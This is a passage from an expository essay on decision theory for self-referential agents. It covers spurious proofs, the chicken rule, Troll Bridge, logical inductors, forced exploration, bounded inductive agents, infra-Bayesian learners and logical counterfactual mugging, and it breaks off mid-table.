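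Suppose the agent tests the value 0 first for the $10 bill and the value 5 first for the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then record 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, and it would take the $5. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take it". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

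If the agent tests 10 first for the $10 bill, it records 10 and chooses correctly. It also chooses correctly if it tests 0 first for both bills and breaks ties in favour of the $10, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would record 0 for both bills and the tie-break would give it the $10, so PA cannot prove the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

An agent without an oracle might look at short proofs first. This works in the simple problem because the sensible proof is short. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, shows how this approach can fail. It adds a long calculation to the part of U() that handles the $10 bill, just before that part returns 10. The sensible proof now has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay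 short. If U() returns 0 instead of 10 after the calculation, the agent may make the right choice because of the same kind of spurious proof, so a designer who tested only that case would miss the flaw.

In Slepnev's main example, the agent receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious program can search only for a proof that taking the $5 is best. By Löb's theorem, it finds one, and the proof passes the check. An error-free theorem prover is therefore not enough to make the agent safe.

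### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy is the first step of Slepnev's oracle agent, which immediately takes any action that PA proves it won't take. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov recalls stating the rule as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule blocks the spurious proof here, as it ruled out a false payoff in Newcomb's problem. PA proves from the code of U() that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take it, so PA would have proved something false, which can't happen if PA is sound.

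The rule also blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. A proof of P would now make the agent take the $10 and receive 10, which would make P false, so PA can no longer prove that P follows from its own provability.

This guarantee depends on the oracle as well as the soundness of PA. An ordinary program eventually stops, and PA can prove what it returns by tracing the run. PA can therefore prove that the program doesn't take any of the other actions, and spurious proofs follow. The chicken rule can only stop the agent from finding these spurious proofs. For this to work, the agent must allow longer proofs when it checks whether it will take an action than when it looks for payoffs. Then, if it could find proofs of two different payoffs for one action, it would also find the proof that combines them to show that it won't take that action. An oracle removes the need for these length limits.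 It also makes the order of search irrelevant, because PA proves at most one payoff for any action whose true payoff it can prove.

A designer can get the same protection by having the agent test the highest possible payoff first for every action. Modal UDT searches in this order, which is why it doesn't need a separate chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result for every set of payoffs, if the payoffs depend only on the action.

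The protection works only when an agent evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that this program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med", the payoff would be 3. Someone who used modal UDT's search to find what the program should have done could therefore get the answer "Med".

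Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfying that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and doesn't know whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. Uncertainty about the world doesn't remove the need for the rule. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

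### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats agents protected by the chicken rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, crossing counts as dumb if PA, the theory the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
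|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent. If so, crossing is safe, and a program that simply crosses gets 10.

Consider an agent that crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and hence that the agent doesn't cross.
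3. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be disastrous, so it stays and gets 0. The chicken rule doesn't help, because this agent already follows it for crossing. A proof that the agent doesn't cross would also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent would cross.

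The agent unsurprisingly stays, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that insists on a proof in PA therefore can't establish that the bridge is safe. An agent that uses the stronger theory PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so it crosses, but a troll that checks the consistency of PA+1 stops that agent too. Demski objects that the agent is certain of the worst outcome when it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and that it reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

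Eisenstat devised the example to test Scott Garrabrant's idea about proof length. If PA proves that an action leads to one result, and the shortest proof that it leads to a different result is much longer, perhaps the agent should trust the short proof. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the same kind of agent considers only proofs up to some maximum length. The proof that the risky action goes badly is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of that maximum. Any proof that the action goes well must be longer than the maximum, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the action. By Garrabrant's test, the agent should therefore conclude that the action would go badly.

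### Troll Bridge for an agent that uses probabilities

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't avoid the difficulty here, even though an agent that weighs risks shouldn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks the bridge will blow up with probability e, crossing should be worth 10(1 − e) − 10e = 10 − 20e, which is positive when e is below one half. According to Demski and colleagues, probabilities do avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for agents that try to trust their own future reasoning.

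Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and probability 0 to whatever it can refute. It uses a version of the chicken rule:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it calculates the expected utility of each action by conditioning on that action, takes the better one, and stays if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. With C as before, the argument runs as follows:

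1. Suppose that C is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent gives C probability 1, so if it can condition on crossing at all, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent's theory proves this, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

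The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays. Its estimate of the risk does not affect this result. If the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001 instead of −10, a sensible gambler would cross unless the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999%. The agent would still stay, because it is certain that it would lose by crossing.

Changing the tie-break doesn't help, because the troll can treat crossing on a tie as another dumb reason. One reader replied that an agent unsure of its mathematics would cross on a hunch that the bridge was 99% likely to hold. Demski answered that the hunch lasts only until the agent finds the short proof of C and gives C probability 1. Having the agent try actions at random doesn't help either, because the troll can also punish random crossings. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this random exploration as the learning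 agent's analogue of the chicken rule.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault would cause both the action and the harm. The lesion causes smoking and cancer, while an inconsistency would cause the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge. The agent treats the action as evidence of the fault, so it avoids the action. On this view, Troll Bridge is a counterexample to both proof-based agents and EDT, because both evaluate an action by assuming they take it and working out what follows from that and what they already know.

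Eisenstat locates the error in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search must have succeeded". The search causes the agent to cross, so this step is an inference from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't a way to find out what crossing would lead to. The "do" operation avoids the error because setting an action in a causal graph gives no information about the action's causes.

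Others think the agent is right. One reader of *Troll Bridge* explains that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the bridge will blow up. Another reader adds that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it crossing would have to conclude that PA was inconsistent, and that the agent correctly draws the same conclusion about itself. In this reader's view, the agent is not at fault for lacking the logical certainty it wants. Another reply accepts the inference for an onlooker but rejects it for the agent, arguing that the agent should consider only what its action brings about.

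Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think that it makes sense for the agent to treat the consistency of PA as depending on its action, and that the problem is therefore unfair. Demski agrees that the argument against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether treating consistency this way is reasonable.

In the exchange that followed, Demski first compared the agent to a chess player who sees a forced checkmate that begins by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the rest, and that the move is therefore bad. After a long discussion, Demski conceded that a player may sensibly take a dumb-looking move as a sign of more dumb moves to come, but not when the only reason to call the move dumb is that those later moves would follow. Demski also allowed that the proof-based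 agent's reasoning might be sensible, because that agent never takes risks and so would cross only if something had gone wrong. This defense does not apply to the agent that uses probabilities, which can cross as a calculated risk.

That concession seems right, and it leaves the defenders with a harder case. They can still say that C is true of the second agent. But the implication that led the first agent to take the $5 bill was also true, and nobody thinks that agent chose well. The defenders can point out that PA proves two payoffs for the $10 bill, one of them sensible, whereas in the first version of Troll Bridge it proves only the disastrous one. That makes Troll Bridge a different problem, but it doesn't explain why an agent willing to gamble should ignore the odds.

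### What a correct counterfactual would have to do

A correct logical counterfactual would assign $10 to taking the $10 bill, even for an agent that can prove it will take the other one. In the bridge problem, it would leave the consistency of PA as uncertain as it was before the agent considered crossing. It must also let a predictor's forecast change with the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. So it has to change whatever depends on the agent's output and hold fixed whatever the output depends on. FDT's graph does this if the proof search is drawn upstream of the agent's output. Eisenstat says there is not yet a good equivalent for logical reasoning.

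In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that the agent should cross while still giving probability 1 to everything it has proved. An agent could also cross by giving less weight to proofs, but Demski finds this unprincipled, because more rigorous reasoning would then lead to worse decisions. The agent can cross without discounting its proofs if it stores the value of each action separately from its conditional expectations, so that a proof of C needn't lower the value it assigns to crossing.

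Demski also thinks the two sets of numbers should agree in practice, because someone could otherwise offer the agent a series of bets that guaranteed it a loss. Suppose both sets start at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If C were provable, the conditional expectation of crossing would fall to −10, but the separate value would stay at 10, so the agent would cross for a good reason and the bridge would hold. A proof of C would therefore make C false, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove C. Since C is never proved, the conditional expectation stays at 10 too, and the two numbers disagree only in the imagined case.

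This example stipulates the right numbers. Demski has no worked-out theory of where they would come from, but hopes that an agent could learn them, for instance by crossing many similar bridges safely. One critic objects that such an agent must be willing to disregard a proof in its own system that crossing will end badly, and doubts that the agent could be trusted in other situations. Demski accepts that an agent must be willing to do this in order to cross, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will not cross.

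## Estimating consequences when proof is too slow

A FairBot with a limit on proof length either finds a proof within that limit or learns nothing about its opponent. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to know how likely that program is to cooperate before any proof is available. The agent could assign probabilities to mathematical claims, or it could learn from the results of its past choices. Both methods give an estimate whenever the agent has to act, but neither guarantees a good estimate for an action the agent never takes.

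### Sentences priced like shares

Logical induction treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives "program X cooperates" a probability of 70% today, anyone may buy or sell shares in that sentence today for 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues build the theory from three parts:

- The deductive process is a theorem prover that publishes a growing list of proved sentences, day by day.
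- The market is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day.
- A trader is a strategy that responds to the day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, which means that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A win or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values consistent with the theorem prover's output so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

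This is a weaker requirement than the one behind ordinary probability theory, which forbids any odds that would let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. *Logical Induction* credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing how strict the ordinary requirement is. A bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the agent doesn't can guarantee a profit, so only an agent that knew all of mathematics would be safe. A logical inductor may lose money to an efficient trader, but only a limited amount.

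The same paper gives an algorithm that meets the requirement. A trader's orders must change continuously as prices change, which guarantees that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose a simple program produces one sentence a day. Every sentence is a theorem with a very long proof, and the market keeps pricing the day's sentence at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. It never risks more than 60 cents and makes 40 cents each time, so its profits have no limit. In a logical inductor, the price of each sentence on the day it appears must therefore approach $1 as the days go on, even if the proof takes vastly longer. Garrabrant and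 colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

An agent that others predict needs to estimate the consequences of its actions before it can prove them. If a predictor runs the agent's code every day, then "today's prediction matches today's action" is a theorem every day, and a logical inductor learns to rely on it without waiting for either program to finish. Given an easily generated sequence of programs that all halt, it also learns to expect them to halt. If the programs in the sequence never halt, it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit, even if no proof exists that they run forever.

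If there is no usable pattern, as with the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor falls back on frequencies. It is also calibrated, meaning that roughly 30% of the sentences it prices at 30 cents turn out to be true.

The agent's action depends on its probabilities, so it also needs accurate beliefs about those probabilities. If a logical inductor's price for a sentence is clearly between two bounds, the inductor learns to be almost certain that it is. It also handles self-referential sentences, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents". Traders should buy at a lower price, because the sentence is then true, and sell at a higher price, because it is then false. The price converges to 80 cents and stays so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

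A logical inductor also trusts its future self. The probability it assigns to a sentence today is about what it expects to assign later, and if it learns that the later probability will be above 90%, it raises today's to about 90% or more. This holds only if it learns the later probability with limited precision, because exact knowledge would let it predict better than its future self on sentences like the one above. Löb's theorem prevents PA from trusting its own proofs in a comparable way.

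These guarantees apply in the long run, and the known bounds on how quickly they take effect are poor. The algorithm also wastes computing time and doesn't select which questions to work on. A more serious gap for a designer of FDT or UDT is that Garrabrant and colleagues find it unclear whether logical inductors give good estimates of what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true.

### Conditioning on each action

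The simplest way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to condition on each action and take the one with the highest expected utility. Let Aₙ be the agent's action on day n and Uₙ its utility, and let Pₙ and Eₙ be the probabilities and expected values that the day's prices imply. The value of action a is

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = Eₙ(Uₙ · [Aₙ = a]) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a),

where [Aₙ = a] is 1 if the agent takes a and 0 otherwise. This is EDT with probabilities that allow for unfinished mathematics, and the division is defined as long as the agent hasn't ruled out any of its actions.

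In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's code. The agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Because its beliefs are still slightly inaccurate, it also assigns a probability of 0.1% to "I take one box and the predictor is wrong" and 0.1% to "I take both boxes and the predictor is wrong". Given either choice, the probability that the predictor is wrong is therefore 0.1/50, or 0.2%. The expected value of one-boxing is $998,000 and that of two-boxing is $3,000, so the agent takes one box, without anyone having to specify that the prediction depends on the agent's function.

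Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it will take both boxes. The same small error could then assign the remaining 0.1% entirely to cases where it takes one box and the predictor is wrong. The agent would be certain that if it took one box, the box would be empty. The error can therefore completely determine the estimated value of an unlikely action, even though it was harmless for a likely one.

Further learning doesn't necessarily correct this. In another version of the choice between a $5 and a $10 bill, the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, so the theorem prover can't immediately prove the bill's value. Suppose that on day n the agent assigns probability 1/(n + 1)² to taking the $10 bill, with nine tenths of that probability on getting nothing and one tenth on getting $10. The $10 bill then has a conditional expected value of $1 every day, so the agent takes the $5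 every day.

A trader could try to profit by selling shares in "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing", which always turn out to be worthless. Selling one share a day brings in 0.9/(n + 1)² dollars on day n, which adds up to less than 60 cents even if the market stays open forever. Selling vast numbers of shares would bring in more, but the trader's possible losses must stay limited, and each share could cost it a dollar until the theorem prover settles whether that share pays out. The market's mistaken estimate can therefore persist without making the market exploitable.

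This is one of the two obstacles Garrabrant describes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The other is that the agent updates on every mathematical fact it learns. The result is the same as in the original five-and-ten problem, but without a spurious proof. Bets about what the $10 bill would yield are settled only if the agent takes it, so bad bets never lose money if it never does.

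### What forced exploration distorts

The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally. If it picks a bill at random on 2% of days, it takes the $10 on at least 1% of days. Over 10,000 days it gets about 100 payoffs of $10, and traders who bet that the bill was worthless lose each time. The probability of taking the $10 also can't shrink towards zero, so the agent's estimate has to become accurate.

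This works well unless someone predicts the agent's choices. Suppose the agent usually takes one box in Newcomb's problem and explores in the same way, taking both boxes on about 1% of days. The predictor knows its usual choice but can't foresee the random draws, so she always fills box B. One-boxing pays $1,000,000, and the occasional two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent concludes that two-boxing is better and makes it the usual choice. The predictor then leaves box B empty. Two-boxing now pays $1,000 and the occasional one-boxing pays nothing, so the agent never switches back.

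Exploration has taught the agent to behave like a CDT agent, because a random draw breaks the link between action and prediction just as the "do" operation does. Twins who explore independently also learn to behave this way, since each finds that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher reward. James Bell and colleagues studied such learners in 2021, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. Agents that learn a value for each action can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, which still look best once the agent has adopted them, and here that rules out one-boxing but allows two-boxing.

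If the predictor can also foresee the exploration, perhaps because she has the code and current state of the agent's random number generator, the agent instead learns that one-boxing pays more. This is because the contents of box B then match the agent's actual choice even on exploration days.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise unpredictably, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on their doing so. They also show that minimising regret, a common goal for learners that randomise, can favour the wrong action. Regret is the difference between the reward the best option would have given and the reward the agent received.

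In their variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) · p/4,

which rises from 1/4 when p is 0 to 3/4 when p is 1. Its expected regret is p²/4, which is zero only when p is 0. An agent that minimises regret therefore always takes option 2 and earns a third of what it could. It does so only to reduce the value of an option that it wouldn't have taken.

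### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory that doesn't assign any reward to an option the agent leaves untaken. Their "boundedly rational inductive agent" faces a long series of decision problems. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. The agent must meet two conditions:

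- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose such an agent keeps taking the $5 bill. If $10 counts as a reward of 1, the agent earns and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts a higher reward in every round, so the agent has to test it, even without random exploration. Every test yields a reward of exactly 1, so the agent never gets a reason to reject the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1 from some round onward. Since its estimates can't stay above its average reward, it must take the $10 in nearly every round.

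An auction can produce this behaviour. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis whose promised rewards keep falling short soon runs out of money, but each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, such as 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always afford to bid again eventually. The total allowance in round n is at most about 1.64/n, which becomes too small to inflate the agent's estimates. If the hypotheses obey some limit on computing time, the agent needs only slightly more time than that limit.

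The same reasoning gives a general theorem. If some option pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify that option and calculate L, then the agent will earn at least L on average in the long run. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to take one box. If the agent tests the hypothesis that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, it gets only $1,000 each time, so it can safely reject that hypothesis. If the predictor makes random mistakes 1% of the time, one-boxing pays $990,000 on average, and a similar theorem about random rewards applies.

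This depends on the predictor foreseeing the agent's tests as well as its usual choice. A predictor who runs the agent's program will foresee both, because the tests are part of the program. If she knows only the usual choice, the problem with exploration returns.

The inductive agent can also handle a problem on which an agent that knows all logical facts contradicts itself. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option 0 pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was going to choose, and the other would then be better. The inductive agent learns to take option 0 without having to work out what option 1 would have paid, because the hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 1/2 for option 0 is always correct.

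Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents generally side with EDT. The agents also condition on what they see, and the theorem implies that this loses them money in the transparent Newcomb problem. Taking both boxes when box B is visibly full always pays $1,001,000. If an agent saw a full box in every round and took only that box, it would earn less than it could from an option it can easily identify, which the theorem rules out. So it learns to take both boxes, and an accurate predictor stops filling box B.

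The theory allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but does not predict it. With the payoffs from the open-source version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of their agents comes arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern. In their construction, the two agents cooperate in most rounds and use the rest to test hypotheses. During a test, the opponent makes the move that is worst for the testing agent, so an agent testing a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 3 gets only 1. Two agents built separately would have no obvious way to coordinate their tests like this.

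The theory uses experience in place of logical counterfactuals. The agent needs many rounds, aims only for the reward in the current round, and may do badly for a long time at first. The theory provides no guidance for a problem that an agent will face only once.

### Scoring a policy by its worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, starts from a different limitation. A Bayesian learner has reliable guarantees only if one of its hypotheses describes the real world, and an agent can't hold a complete description of a world that contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be a set of environments that the agent doesn't try to assign probabilities to. The agent scores each policy by its expected utility in the worst environment of the set, then takes the policy with the best score:

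argmax over π in Π of min over μ in Ψ(π) of E_μ(u).

Here Ψ(π) is the set of environments the agent considers possible if its policy is π, and μ is one of them. Because the set may depend on the policy, it can include environments containing predictors and others who respond to what the agent would do.

The agent also stores a number, called an offset, with each environment. When it updates on an observation, it keeps the part of the environment that fits the observation and adds the expected utility of the branches ruled out to the offset. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the $45 expected value of paying consists of −$5 from heads and $50 from tails. After the agent sees heads, the $50 moves into the offset, so the total is still $45. The total for refusing is still zero, so the agent pays. This assumes that Ψ correctly describes what Omega does under each policy, and that any later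 rescaling is the same for each policy.

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working implementation of such a learner, for simple problems in which each round stands alone. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's expected payoff is

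10 · [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p helps if 10(2α − 1) > 1, which means α > 0.55. At an accuracy of 90%, always taking one box is worth $9 and always taking both $2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the simulated agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it, which is optimal. Aryal and colleagues report that it also behaved optimally in other problems with predictors, some of which require a random choice.

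The Newcomb result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and had nothing to learn. There was only one environment for each policy, so the worst-case rule had no effect. The agent took one box because the programmers had given it a model with the correct payoff for every policy. The policy was an input to that model, so the agent never had to suppose that a fixed program returned something other than its actual output. An agent without such a model would still need to find out how predictors respond to policies it has never adopted.

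The other experiments do test the worst-case rule. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or "arms", that each pay 1 or nothing. The chance of a payout is between 30% and 70% for arm 1 and between 40% and 80% for arm 2, and an unknown and possibly hostile process resets it before each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does not switch even if arm 1 has been paying better, because arm 1's odds might drop once it does. At worst, it earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than it would have with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls arm 1 could earn 0.5 less. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior. Aryal and colleagues chose priors that favour arm 1 to illustrate the danger, but they note that a uniform prior would favour arm 2.

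In the last experiment, one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and guards against the worse case, while the Bayesian agents start with a definite probability of being in one. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected value. Regret is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

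| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule helps a great deal if the alternative is a badly mistaken prior, and makes no difference if the prior is right and most worlds are dangerous. When most worlds are safe, it loses a lot of reward. The median regret is 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times and losing 0.4 each time. The theory doesn't determine which uncertainties should be handled this way, so a designer has to decide.

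### Agents that predict their own actions

A standard reinforcement learner has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as something separate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this separation. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as everything it observes. The agent's own action is then evidence about which universe it is in. If h is the history so far, w(λ | h) is the probability of universe λ, and ρ is the agent's overall prediction, then considering action a changes the probability of λ to

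w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Conditioning on an action raises the probability of universes in which the agent was likely to take it. The agent evaluates each action using these revised probabilities, so this method is a form of evidential decision theory (EDT).

For example, an agent might play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent gives a probability of 40% to universes where both cooperate, 40% to those where both defect, and 10% to each of the mixed cases. If it considers cooperating, the probability that the other agent cooperates becomes 40/50, or 80%, and cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it considers defecting, that probability becomes 20%, and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so it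 cooperates. An agent that treated the two choices as independent would give the other a 50% chance of cooperating either way, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

The cooperation comes entirely from the prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's initial beliefs about its own policy and its environment are independent, it behaves just like a standard learner. They argue that a sensible prior will connect the two, because similar agents are common. AI systems may share a base model, and animals share genes. Favouring simpler universes also leads to such a prior. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two copies takes barely more, whereas describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. A prior that halves a universe's probability for every extra bit therefore makes a universe with two copies far more probable than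 one with any particular unrelated pair.

The agent asks which universe it would turn out to be in, given the action. It never supposes that its program returns something it doesn't, so it doesn't need logical counterfactuals. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside, partly because it is hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions. They prefer conditional probabilities to the "do" operation because the predictive models behind current AI systems already estimate them. Their agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem if it has learned that predictions match actions. But it conditions on its whole history, so it takes both boxes when it can see that box B is full, and it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

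Self-prediction can also reduce the computation needed for planning. A simpler version of the agent looks only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the future reward it expects if it keeps behaving as it predicts. Its history already contains many small improvements made this way, so it learns to predict further ones. Under additional assumptions, its behaviour converges to that of an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead.

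The theory relies on two assumptions. The first, a "grain of truth", is that the agent gives positive probability to the universe it lives in. Its predictions then converge to the truth, even if other agents are learning at the same time. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its list of hypotheses. Adding the missing universe to the list changes the agent, and therefore which universe is the true one. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with idealised constructions, one of which extends the "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

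The other assumption is a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every action keeps some positive probability after any history. This prevents division by zero, and a single universe in which the agent acts at random is enough to satisfy it. But the resulting estimates can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent has settled into mutual defection with its twin. It assigns 99% probability to a universe where both always defect, and 1% to a universe where it acts at random while the twin defects. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the first universe, because it never cooperates there. In the remaining universe cooperating earns nothing, so the agent keeps defecting.

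This is the cosmic ray problem again, since an unexpected action is evidence that something unusual is controlling the agent. The convergence theorem covers only what actually happens, which the agent already predicts correctly, so better data won't help. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, and converging to an equilibrium that reflects the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

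## Committing before the mathematics is known

An agent that uses a logical inductor improves its estimates as it thinks, and it acts on each new result as soon as it has one. Acting on a result can leave the agent worse off if someone else's decision depended on what the agent would do with that result.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Today nobody can compute the digit, so everyone thinks it equally likely to be odd or even. Omega estimates the probability that the agent will hand over $10 if the digit is even. Tomorrow everyone gets a faster computer and works out the digit. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $100 with the probability it estimated today. If it is even, Omega asks for the $10.

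By the agent's beliefs today, being certain to pay is worth $45, as in the original problem. Tomorrow, if the agent computes the digit and finds it is even, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. So it refuses, and if Omega foresaw this, the agent had no chance of getting the $100.

UDT's formula doesn't prevent this. It leaves out the agent's observations, but it calculates expected values using the distribution p, which the agent's calculation has changed. Once p gives "the digit is even" a probability of 1, refusing has the higher expected value. An agent can therefore still update on its computations even if it never updates on its observations. A prior that obeyed the standard laws of probability would be no better, because it would have to give the true parity a probability of 1 from the start.

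In this version, Omega acts on an estimate it made before the calculation, so nobody has to imagine that pi is different. In other versions, Omega knows that the digit is odd and works out what the agent would have done if it had been even, so Omega itself needs a logical counterfactual.

Garrabrant isolates the difficulty in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* with a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b and takes either $5 or $10. A predictor who is far more powerful than the agent, but does not know b, estimates how likely the agent is to take the $5 if b is 0. If b is 1, the agent also receives $100 times that estimate. With an accurate predictor, the four possible policies earn:

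| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
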